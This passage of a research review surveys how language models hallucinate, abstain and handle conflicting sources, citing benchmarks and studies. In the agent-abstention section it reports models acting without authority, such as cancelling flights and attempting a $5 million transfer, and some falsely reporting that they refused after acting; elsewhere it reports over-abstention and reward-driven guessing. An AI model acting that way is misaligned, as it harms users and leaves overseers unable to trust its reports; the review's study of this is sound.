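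A model contains more of this information than it uses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the signals from both groups and decide whether to answer. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, against 69.2% for the unchanged models, and reduced both kinds of error. (The 75.5% in the table follows from this accuracy, because half the questions had answers.) A similar network that read other, randomly chosen parts of the model did no better than the unchanged models. The first network's advantage shrank to about seven percentage points on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on.

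The study covers only questions that have no available answer, so it doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday for a real person.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of false answers to ordinary trivia questions in individual neurons. They trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activity whether an answer was false, with a penalty that forced it to rely on as few neurons as possible, and it needed less than 0.1% of them. For Gemma-3-27B, it was right about 83.6% of trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for one using the same number of random neurons. The same neurons usually also predicted invented answers about things that don't exist, although in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse on these than random neurons.

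Besides changing factual answers, strengthening these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, rely on misleading text, abandon a correct answer when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance and regard fabrication as one form of a general tendency to give users what they ask for. The neurons also predicted hallucination in the corresponding base models, which suggests that the neurons formed during pretraining.

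Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models and confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict false answers. Prediction was excellent for biomedical questions, good for trivia and poor for questions people typed into a search engine. But the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons behaved much like others that the method had not selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that only partly overlapped.

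Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma 3 4B's share of correct trivia answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their strength also lowered it slightly. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so the drop could come from more refusals, more wrong answers or both. So far, these neurons seem more useful for warning of false answers than for preventing them.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

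Fine-tuning can alter both what a model knows and how readily it answers. If the example responses state facts that the base model never learned, fine-tuning trains the model to make claims without the knowledge to support them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with question-and-answer pairs, some containing facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the pairs that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its errors about things it had known before increased roughly linearly. Stopping the training early avoided much of this increase.

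A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), includes a "forgetting law" in its analysis, which treats the lost knowledge itself as part of the problem. R-Tuning, which predates both papers, instead tries to change the model's habit of answering. Terven and colleagues describe it as building training examples around the apparent boundary of the model's knowledge, so that the model learns to express uncertainty beyond it.

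### How reinforcement learning removes "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own attempts, so the effect on abstention depends on which responses go unrewarded. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply always scored 0.

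After this training, three of the four models declined at most 1% of unanswerable mathematics problems, and the fourth declined at most 8%. In some cases, training had cut the rate at which a model declined by more than 80%. One of the unanswerable problems was to find which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive integers, without being told where the list started. A trained model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

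The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which another model had written by removing or changing details in the originals. For these, only "I don't know" earned the point. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics, declined | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 9% | 99% |
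| MATH-500, correct | 72% | 72% |
| Grade-school problems, correct | 90% | 85% |
| AMC 2023 competition, correct | 57% | 50% |

The model got better at telling defective problems from sound ones. It learned to decline nearly all the defective problems while still solving most of the sound ones it could solve before. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to decline. None of the factual questions in the table, such as "where are all aliens located?", has an answer. The tests with answerable questions were all mathematical, so they can't show whether a model that declines 99% of the unanswerable factual questions would still answer ordinary ones.

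The reward also explains a limit of the method. Suppose a problem has a probability u of being unanswerable, and the model has a probability p of solving it if it is sound. Answering then earns (1 − u) × p on average and declining earns u, so the model should decline only if

u > (1 − u) × p.

If a problem is clearly sound, u is zero and the model should guess even when p is 5%. The training teaches a model to spot defective questions, but gives it no incentive to say that a sound question is too hard. If the model can't tell whether a problem is sound and u stays at 10%, it should decline whenever p is below 11%. This may explain some of the correct answers lost on the AMC problems, where all four models scored 3 to 10 points lower.

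### Rewards for honest uncertainty

A reward has to treat errors as worse than abstentions to encourage a model to abstain on hard but answerable questions. TruthRL, a 2025 method, uses three levels of reward, typically 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. These values build a single confidence threshold of 50% into the model, whatever the user's needs.

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, leaves the threshold open. The model gives an answer along with its confidence q, and its reward is

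c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. When the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if it reports 80%, but only 0.60 if it claims to be certain. A user or a program can then apply any threshold to the reported confidence.

If the model gives an answer it knows to be wrong and reports 0% confidence, it scores 0. With the squared penalty, this can't beat an honest answer, which scores p² on average and so never averages below 0. With log loss as the penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving deliberately wrong answers, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless.

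### Agents that should not act

A model working as an agent, with tools that change things in the world, may have to abstain from an action instead of an answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should carry out the task. The other version differs only in one detail that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing parameter, contradictory instructions or a tool that fails, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

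The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro overall but had a different balance:

| | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
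| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

The two models thus differ mainly in their threshold for acting. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier versions in the same family, by 13 and 22 points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. The test dates from spring 2026, so these figures don't describe the latest models.

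An agent can do harm before it detects a problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before reporting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the critical action and then reported that it had refused.

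When the reason to stop emerged during a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar inside smaller models, where a signal against answering was present but didn't determine the outcome. Task-solving ability alone doesn't seem to help. Within a single model, success on one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly associated with failure on the other.

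### Better discrimination or a different threshold

A model that makes fewer errors after training may have become better at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may just abstain more. A comparison by Terven and colleagues in October 2026 helps to separate the two. They asked Qwen3-14B 2,000 trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%, and tried both retraining the model and filtering its answers.

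The reinforcement learning reward depended on the stated threshold. Earlier in the work, penalising errors during training had produced much better scores than rewarding correct answers alone. The new runs compared ways of applying the penalty, such as training on each question at several thresholds instead of one. None of these changes improved results consistently across three runs. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the model answered by only about two percentage points, even when the training reward had varied with the threshold.

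The training method compares each response with others to the same question, so a model that almost never abstains gets little training in when to do so. If all eight responses in a group are answers, raising the threshold from 60% to 90% lowers every reward by 0.3 and leaves the comparisons unchanged. The threshold matters only if at least one response is an abstention. If one is, and two of the other seven are correct, the abstention's reward exceeds the average of the others by 0.31 at a threshold of 60% and by 0.61 at 90%.

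For the filters, the original model wrote an answer and a second step estimated the probability that it was correct. The system showed the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. One filter used the original model's own judgement of its answer, either raw or after calibration on 500 other questions. Another, the selector, was a copy of the model with a small add-on, which the researchers had trained on 8,000 answers marked correct or incorrect. Averaged over both thresholds, the results were:

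| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, several thresholds | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Filter, raw confidence | 45.7% | 25.3% | 29.0% |
| Filter, calibrated confidence | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| Trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

Calibrating the original confidence scores removed most of the errors, but also two-thirds of the correct answers. Calibration rescaled the scores without changing their order, so a correct answer still had a 78% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one. The selector raised this to 85% and gave over ten more correct answers per hundred questions than the calibrated filter, without making more errors. Using the 8,000 marked answers only to rescale the original scores brought no benefit, so the gain came from what the selector had learned about the questions and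 answers.

Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the calibrated filter had shown answers to only two of the 2,000 questions. The grading was strict, requiring an exact match with a listed answer, but the selector's advantage barely changed when the researchers reviewed 150 responses and corrected the grades.

Better ranking of answers didn't make the selector useful on another dataset. On 500 questions from that dataset, the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one again rose, from 65% with the original model to 79% with the selector. But the selector's probabilities had been calibrated on trivia and were too high for the new questions. Of the answers it showed, 43% were wrong, and it scored slightly below a system that always abstains.

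Training can therefore improve discrimination, at least when the examples contain something the model can learn to recognise, such as a missing detail in a problem or the signs of a wrong answer. There is weaker evidence that a general penalty for errors improves discrimination, because the reinforcement learning results would look similar if the model had mainly become more cautious. The selector added no facts to the model that wrote the answers, so even with perfect discrimination it could select only correct answers that the model could already give.

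Zong and colleagues used forced guesses to compare prompts, and the same method could also show the effect of training. It gives a discrimination score, which is the percentage of errors that a model withholds plus the percentage of correct answers that it gives, minus 100. For GPT-5 mini, the plain instruction to admit uncertainty scored about 35. The researchers' own prompt, which combines a confidence score, principles of honesty and announced payoffs, scored 44. Showing the same number of answers as that prompt did, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, scored 48. If developers published these scores from before and after training, users could tell whether a lower hallucination rate came from better judgement or from more refusals.

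## Following the source against getting the facts right: search, summaries and reasoning

Giving a model a document can add facts that it never learned, which selecting among its own answers can't do. Chatbots often work from web pages, company files or text that a user has pasted in. The model then has two sources, its training and the supplied text, which sometimes conflict.

### When a document contradicts what a model learned

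Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gives the example of an obscure film called *Supercock*. Gus Trikonis directed it, but a supplied text names David Nutter. If the model learned the correct name in training, both names can influence its answer. Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, mainly retrieve learned facts, while others mainly bring in the supplied text. The two signals compete, and the outcome can be an error in the facts, in faithfulness to the text, or in both:

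| | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows the document | No error | Factuality error |
| Model follows its memory | Both kinds of error | Faithfulness error |

A model that always follows the document repeats all of the document's mistakes. Always answering from memory avoids this but misses any corrections or news the document contains.

*ClashEval* (2024) is one of the few experiments to measure both sides in the same models. It looked at cases where only the document or only the model's memory was right:

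| Model | Adopted a wrong document | Kept a wrong memory despite a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

These models are old, but comparing them shows that the trade-off isn't fixed. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both used the correct document about 90% of the time, but Claude Opus adopted half as many wrong ones. This means it was better at distinguishing correct documents from wrong ones, rather than just more likely to reject any document.

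Whether scepticism helps depends on the documents. Suppose the document is right in a share x of disagreements and the model's memory is right in the rest. Always following the document gives a correct answer with probability x. Claude Opus, which kept its correct memory 58.5% of the time when the document was wrong, is right with probability

0.901x + 0.585(1 − x).

Relying on Claude Opus's judgement and always following the document are equally accurate when the document is right in about 86% of disagreements. If documents are right in half of disagreements, Claude Opus's judgement gives 74% correct answers, compared with 50% for always following the document. If they are right in 95%, its judgement gives 89%, so a system with a very reliable collection would do better to always follow the document.

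Newer models can follow a false statement in the prompt almost every time. Jeripity Venkata put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Models also followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. When Llama 4 Maverick had answered first, it followed the false sentence for 85% of the least popular subjects but only 54% of the most popular.

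The instructions mattered even more. The five models almost always followed the document when told to answer only from it, but when told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. High deference is therefore partly a response to what the user probably wants, since people who supply a text usually expect the model to use it.

Differences in the documents also explain some contradictory results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, whose other details still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, which contained fewer clues that it was false.

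A model can tell the user that the sources disagree instead of silently choosing one. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models on questions about health, psychology and economics that all five could reliably answer unaided. They gave the models a plausible document, written by another model, that supported a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models adopted the wrong answer in most cases, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, which users may never see, than in the justification they gave.

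Responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, though some still followed the document. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the mistake. Both responses protect the leaflet's readers, but correcting the mistake also gives the user a usable draft.

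Neither of these experiments tested models with documents that corrected their errors, so the results can't show whether a model that resists a false document would also resist a true correction. *ClashEval*'s comparison therefore needs repeating with current models.

Alignment training can also cause faithfulness errors. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied summaries of sources whose message conflicts with what that training teaches. Removing safety data from post-training made summaries more faithful overall, mainly on safety topics, but also made the models substantially less aligned.

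### New errors from search

In search-augmented answering, also called retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks for documents before the model writes. This turns a question about the world into a question about a text, and it creates opportunities for error at each stage:

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Pages or files enter the searchable collection | They are false, outdated or planted by an attacker |
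| Retrieval | The system writes a query and fetches passages | It finds the wrong page or misses the relevant part |
| Writing | The model answers from the passages | It misreads them, adds details or cites a page that doesn't support the claim |

For short factual questions, search removes most errors. In the *Nature* experiment, GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA correctly without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with search. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are wrong, so little room for improvement remains.

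Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each question starts a conversation with two follow-up questions, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims. A language model acting as judge looks up each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. This includes true claims with bad citations, so the hallucination rate isn't the share of claims that are false. For programming, the judge marks as a hallucination any response that uses packages or functions that don't exist.

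| Hallucination rate | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter. But GPT's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming rose slightly, by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

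Search helped models cite real sources much more than it helped them report those sources accurately. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. Checking only that a cited paper exists would miss errors like one in the study, where a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

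Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they had to write about papers they had not read in full. Later in the conversation, the models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer.

Fan and colleagues also separately tested models with short questions. The models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers but often guessed about real, obscure ones, so search is most needed for the latter. The training data probably contains enough about a real but obscure title to prompt a guess, but not enough to make the guess correct.

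### Legal research tools

Law was an early test of whether search could solve hallucination, because legal research companies already had large, reliable collections to search. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues examined leading AI legal research tools and found errors in 17% to 33% of answers.

*HalluHard* takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from that work, but its rates with search, 33.0% for Claude and 35.6% for GPT, aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Magesh and colleagues counted answers that contained a failure, while Fan and colleagues counted individual claims that failed. If an answer made five independent claims, each with a 33% chance of failing, 86% of answers would contain at least one failure. Fan and colleagues also tested general chatbots searching the open web, not specialised tools searching legal databases. Their results show that legal questions remain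 hard for chatbots with search, but not whether the legal tools have improved.

### Whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer. This could reduce factual errors, since the model may detect mistakes, but it could make summaries worse if the model adds conclusions that aren't in the source.

The evidence on factual errors mildly favours reasoning. On *HalluHard*, without search, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial grid worlds where the correct answer is always known. On its hardest questions, reasoning reduced the hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

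More reasoning isn't always better. On *HalluHard*'s legal questions, the rates at different levels of reasoning effort were:

| | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

At higher effort, both models also made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more opportunities for error.

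Longer reasoning can lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, declined a question at low reasoning effort. At higher effort, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and gave a wrong answer. Its reasoning repeated the guess and invented details to support it, but contained no new evidence.

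The best-known evidence that reasoning makes summaries less faithful to their source comes from a leaderboard run by the AI company Vectara. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the current version launched in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

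However, these models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and the leaderboard's method may favour brief summaries. It scores each summary as a whole, so every extra claim is another chance for the summary to fail.

Another leaderboard, FaithJudge, doesn't show the same pattern. It uses a language model as the judge and gives it examples of errors that people have marked. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Whether reasoning models look worse can therefore depend on the choice of texts and judge.

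A fairer test varies how much a single model reasons. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) did this with GPT-5 on how-to articles, scientific papers and tables. As reasoning increased, scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness fell, while the summaries' similarity to reference summaries stayed about the same. The same experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results.

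*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports a counterexample. On book-length texts, a version of the open model Qwen trained to reason was more faithful than its ordinary counterpart but included fewer of the key facts, so it may have avoided some errors by saying less.

Reasoning may harm summaries because each step can add something that isn't in the text. *GRACE* (2026) checked individual steps of reasoning about supplied texts. On average, 23.8% of steps were unfaithful in three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, and 43.7% in five smaller ones.

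GPT-5 comes closest to showing the suspected trade-off, since reasoning reduced its unsupported claims on *HalluHard* but made its summaries less faithful. But these results come from different tests with different settings. To establish the trade-off, researchers would need to measure both kinds of error in the same model at the same levels of reasoning.

### Requests for code that cannot exist

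Sometimes the user's own request is misleading. If a programmer asks how to use a software package that doesn't exist, a model that goes along with the request has to invent the package's features.

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests. Some named packages that nobody has published, and others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. For comparison, they changed 91 of the requests slightly to make them solvable. Across 17 open models, 54% of the responses to impossible requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were sound answers, such as ones that corrected a misspelled package name.

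Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but only somewhat better at recognising invented names:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This fits the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can work out that two requirements contradict each other, but it can't deduce whether someone has published a package called dotenv-vault-lite. Nobody has, yet 16 of the 17 models supplied code for it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. Made-up packages are dangerous because an attacker can register the name and wait for programmers to install it.

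The models accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time, but they accepted correctly spelled names of fictional JavaScript packages 94% of the time. Requests presented as internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, about 21 percentage points more than casual questions or questions from learners.

Only one in 1,547 responses to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, but that figure leaves out cases where a model never replied. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate at 23%, used its whole text allowance on reasoning for 28 of the 361 requests and gave no answer. Eight of the 28 were solvable. Dasu and colleagues counted these as failed outputs instead of refusals, but the user gets no answer either way. With an allowance eight times larger, the model finished 23 of the 28.

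Reasoning didn't reliably help. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder, a non-reasoning model of the same size, did so on 37%. The study covers no closed models, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial assistants would respond.

### Checking against the source

Kalai and Vempala wrote that there is no statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur, because anyone with the document could check the output and filter out the mistakes. This is correct in principle, since a program that only copied sentences from the document would never add an unsupported statement. However, it would write poor summaries and could still mislead by quoting out of context.

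Some models come close to this ideal on narrow tasks. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) asks for figures that don't appear in a long document. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided inventing evidence 100% of the time, compared with 98.1% for GPT-5.5 and 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. However, a model that always replied that the figure was missing would also score 100%. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this weakness by pairing each question with one text that contains the answer and one that doesn't. A model does well only if it answers from the first and abstains on the second.

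Automatic checkers miss many hallucinations. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results for five checkers on answers written from supplied documents. Four caught only 14% to 27% of the answers that contained hallucinations. One of these four raised no false alarms, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the answers with hallucinations. The fifth caught 72%, and about 15% of its warnings were false alarms.

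Suppose a share e of draft answers contain an error, a checker catches a share s of these, and it wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones. If the system withholds every flagged answer, the share of the remaining answers that contain an error is

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

If 10% of drafts contain errors, a checker that catches 27% of those drafts and raises no false alarms lowers the error rate only to 7.5%. One that catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers lowers the rate to 3.1%, but withholds 18 sound answers in every 1,000 drafts. Using a checker therefore still involves a trade-off between fabricated and withheld answers, though a better checker can reduce both.

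Even people with the source in front of them sometimes disagree about whether it supports a claim. To test *HalluHard*'s automatic judge, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking about 120 claims about research papers, and they disagreed on whether the source supported the claim in 7.5% of cases. The judge, which reads the full text, matched their agreed verdicts 88% of the time on this question and 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct. An older method that reads only search snippets matched them 82% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

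The automatic judge is also cheap. Its searches cost about 11 cents for ten responses, plus the language model's fees, and the total was about a third of what a commercial model with its own web search cost for the same job. That is affordable for a legal brief, but the operator of a free chatbot might not accept the added delay and expense of checking every reply.

Checks are most dependable when the question is simple, such as whether a package name appears in an official registry. Even then, a match doesn't show that the package does what the model says. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing pywfm to read oscilloscope files, but the real package of that name has nothing to do with oscilloscopes. Dasu and colleagues found that 43% of all the hallucinations they identified were code that could run but didn't do what it was claimed to do, which a registry check can't detect.

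Some kinds of claims can't always be checked, even against a complete source. For example, even if a document contains the full text of a computer program, no method can always tell whether the program will ever stop. A system can still avoid closed-domain hallucination by stating only what it can verify, but it would then have to leave out some true conclusions.

Checking an answer against its source removes only faithfulness errors. If the source wrongly says that David Nutter directed *Supercock*, an answer that repeats the claim will pass even a perfect check. Catching the mistake requires a second, independent source and a way to decide which one to trust.

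## How far measured rates have fallen, and what was forecast

A second source isn't always available, so it also matters how often models invent facts when they answer from memory. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has provided a public record of this since November 2025. That month, two leading models answered 39% and 49% of its questions wrongly. A year later, the leading models answered between about 2% and about 20% wrongly.

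### How AA-Omniscience works

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) drew the original test's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer in their own words, without search or other tools.

Each model gets a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero, so a wrong answer costs one point (L = 1). Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, H = W/(W + A), which covers only the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly. To find the share of all questions that it got wrong, multiply H by the share it failed to answer correctly:

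W = H × (1 − C).

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43%). Most of the answers it gave were therefore correct, although the 86% could be misread to mean that most were false.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test. It dropped the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors. The test now has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Outsiders can try a separate public set, on which 86 models scored almost exactly as they did on the private set.

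### The record from November 2025 to November 2026

The table combines published accuracy figures with hallucination rates or net scores. The other columns are calculated from these, so they may be off by a point or so.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original questions** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
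| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| **Revised questions** | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Most models guessed in the first round. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models had a net score above zero, meaning the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points, answering about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly.

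Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy and the highest net score, 67. Its hallucination rate, measured only on the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly, is about 57%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

OpenAI's newest models have similar rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable 5.2's, which puts it between about 65% and 79%, so the model was wrong on between about 12% and 21% of all questions. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% on the revised questions, but the new model doesn't necessarily make more errors. If accuracy had risen from 65% to 71%, for example, wrong answers would have stayed at about 17% of the total.

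The lowest published figure for a Google model is Gemini 4 Carbon's. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported in November that it hallucinated 4.2% of the time. The figure matches Carbon's result at medium reasoning effort, and it too is a share of the questions not answered correctly. If Carbon answers about as many questions correctly at medium effort as at high effort, it was wrong on fewer than 2% of all questions. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third on Artificial Analysis' broader index. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers Neon's cost, speed and coding but not its hallucination rate.

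### More knowledge or more abstention

The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to one, so any fall in wrong answers equals the combined rise in the other two. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points, correct answers rose by 24 and abstentions rose by 6, so most of the improvement came from greater knowledge.

The improvement wasn't steady, however. GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 but abstained less, so its hallucination rate rose even though it made fewer errors. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, two-thirds of the improvement came from abstaining more.

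Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers only because it abstained more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that its wrong answers fell by about 14 points compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while its accuracy fell by five. It avoided roughly three errors for each correct answer lost, similar to the consistency check in the *Nature* experiment. Argon might have been able to answer just as many questions correctly as its predecessor, but only forcing it to guess when it would otherwise abstain could show this.

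Carbon then recovered the lost accuracy while staying nearly as cautious. On the revised questions it gave ten more correct answers per hundred than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones, so it scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about four points. Fable 5.2 gives 21 more correct answers per hundred than Carbon and about seven more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty is less than about three points. Fable is probably the better choice for finding leads in an unfamiliar subject, and Carbon for answers that will be copied into a safety manual.

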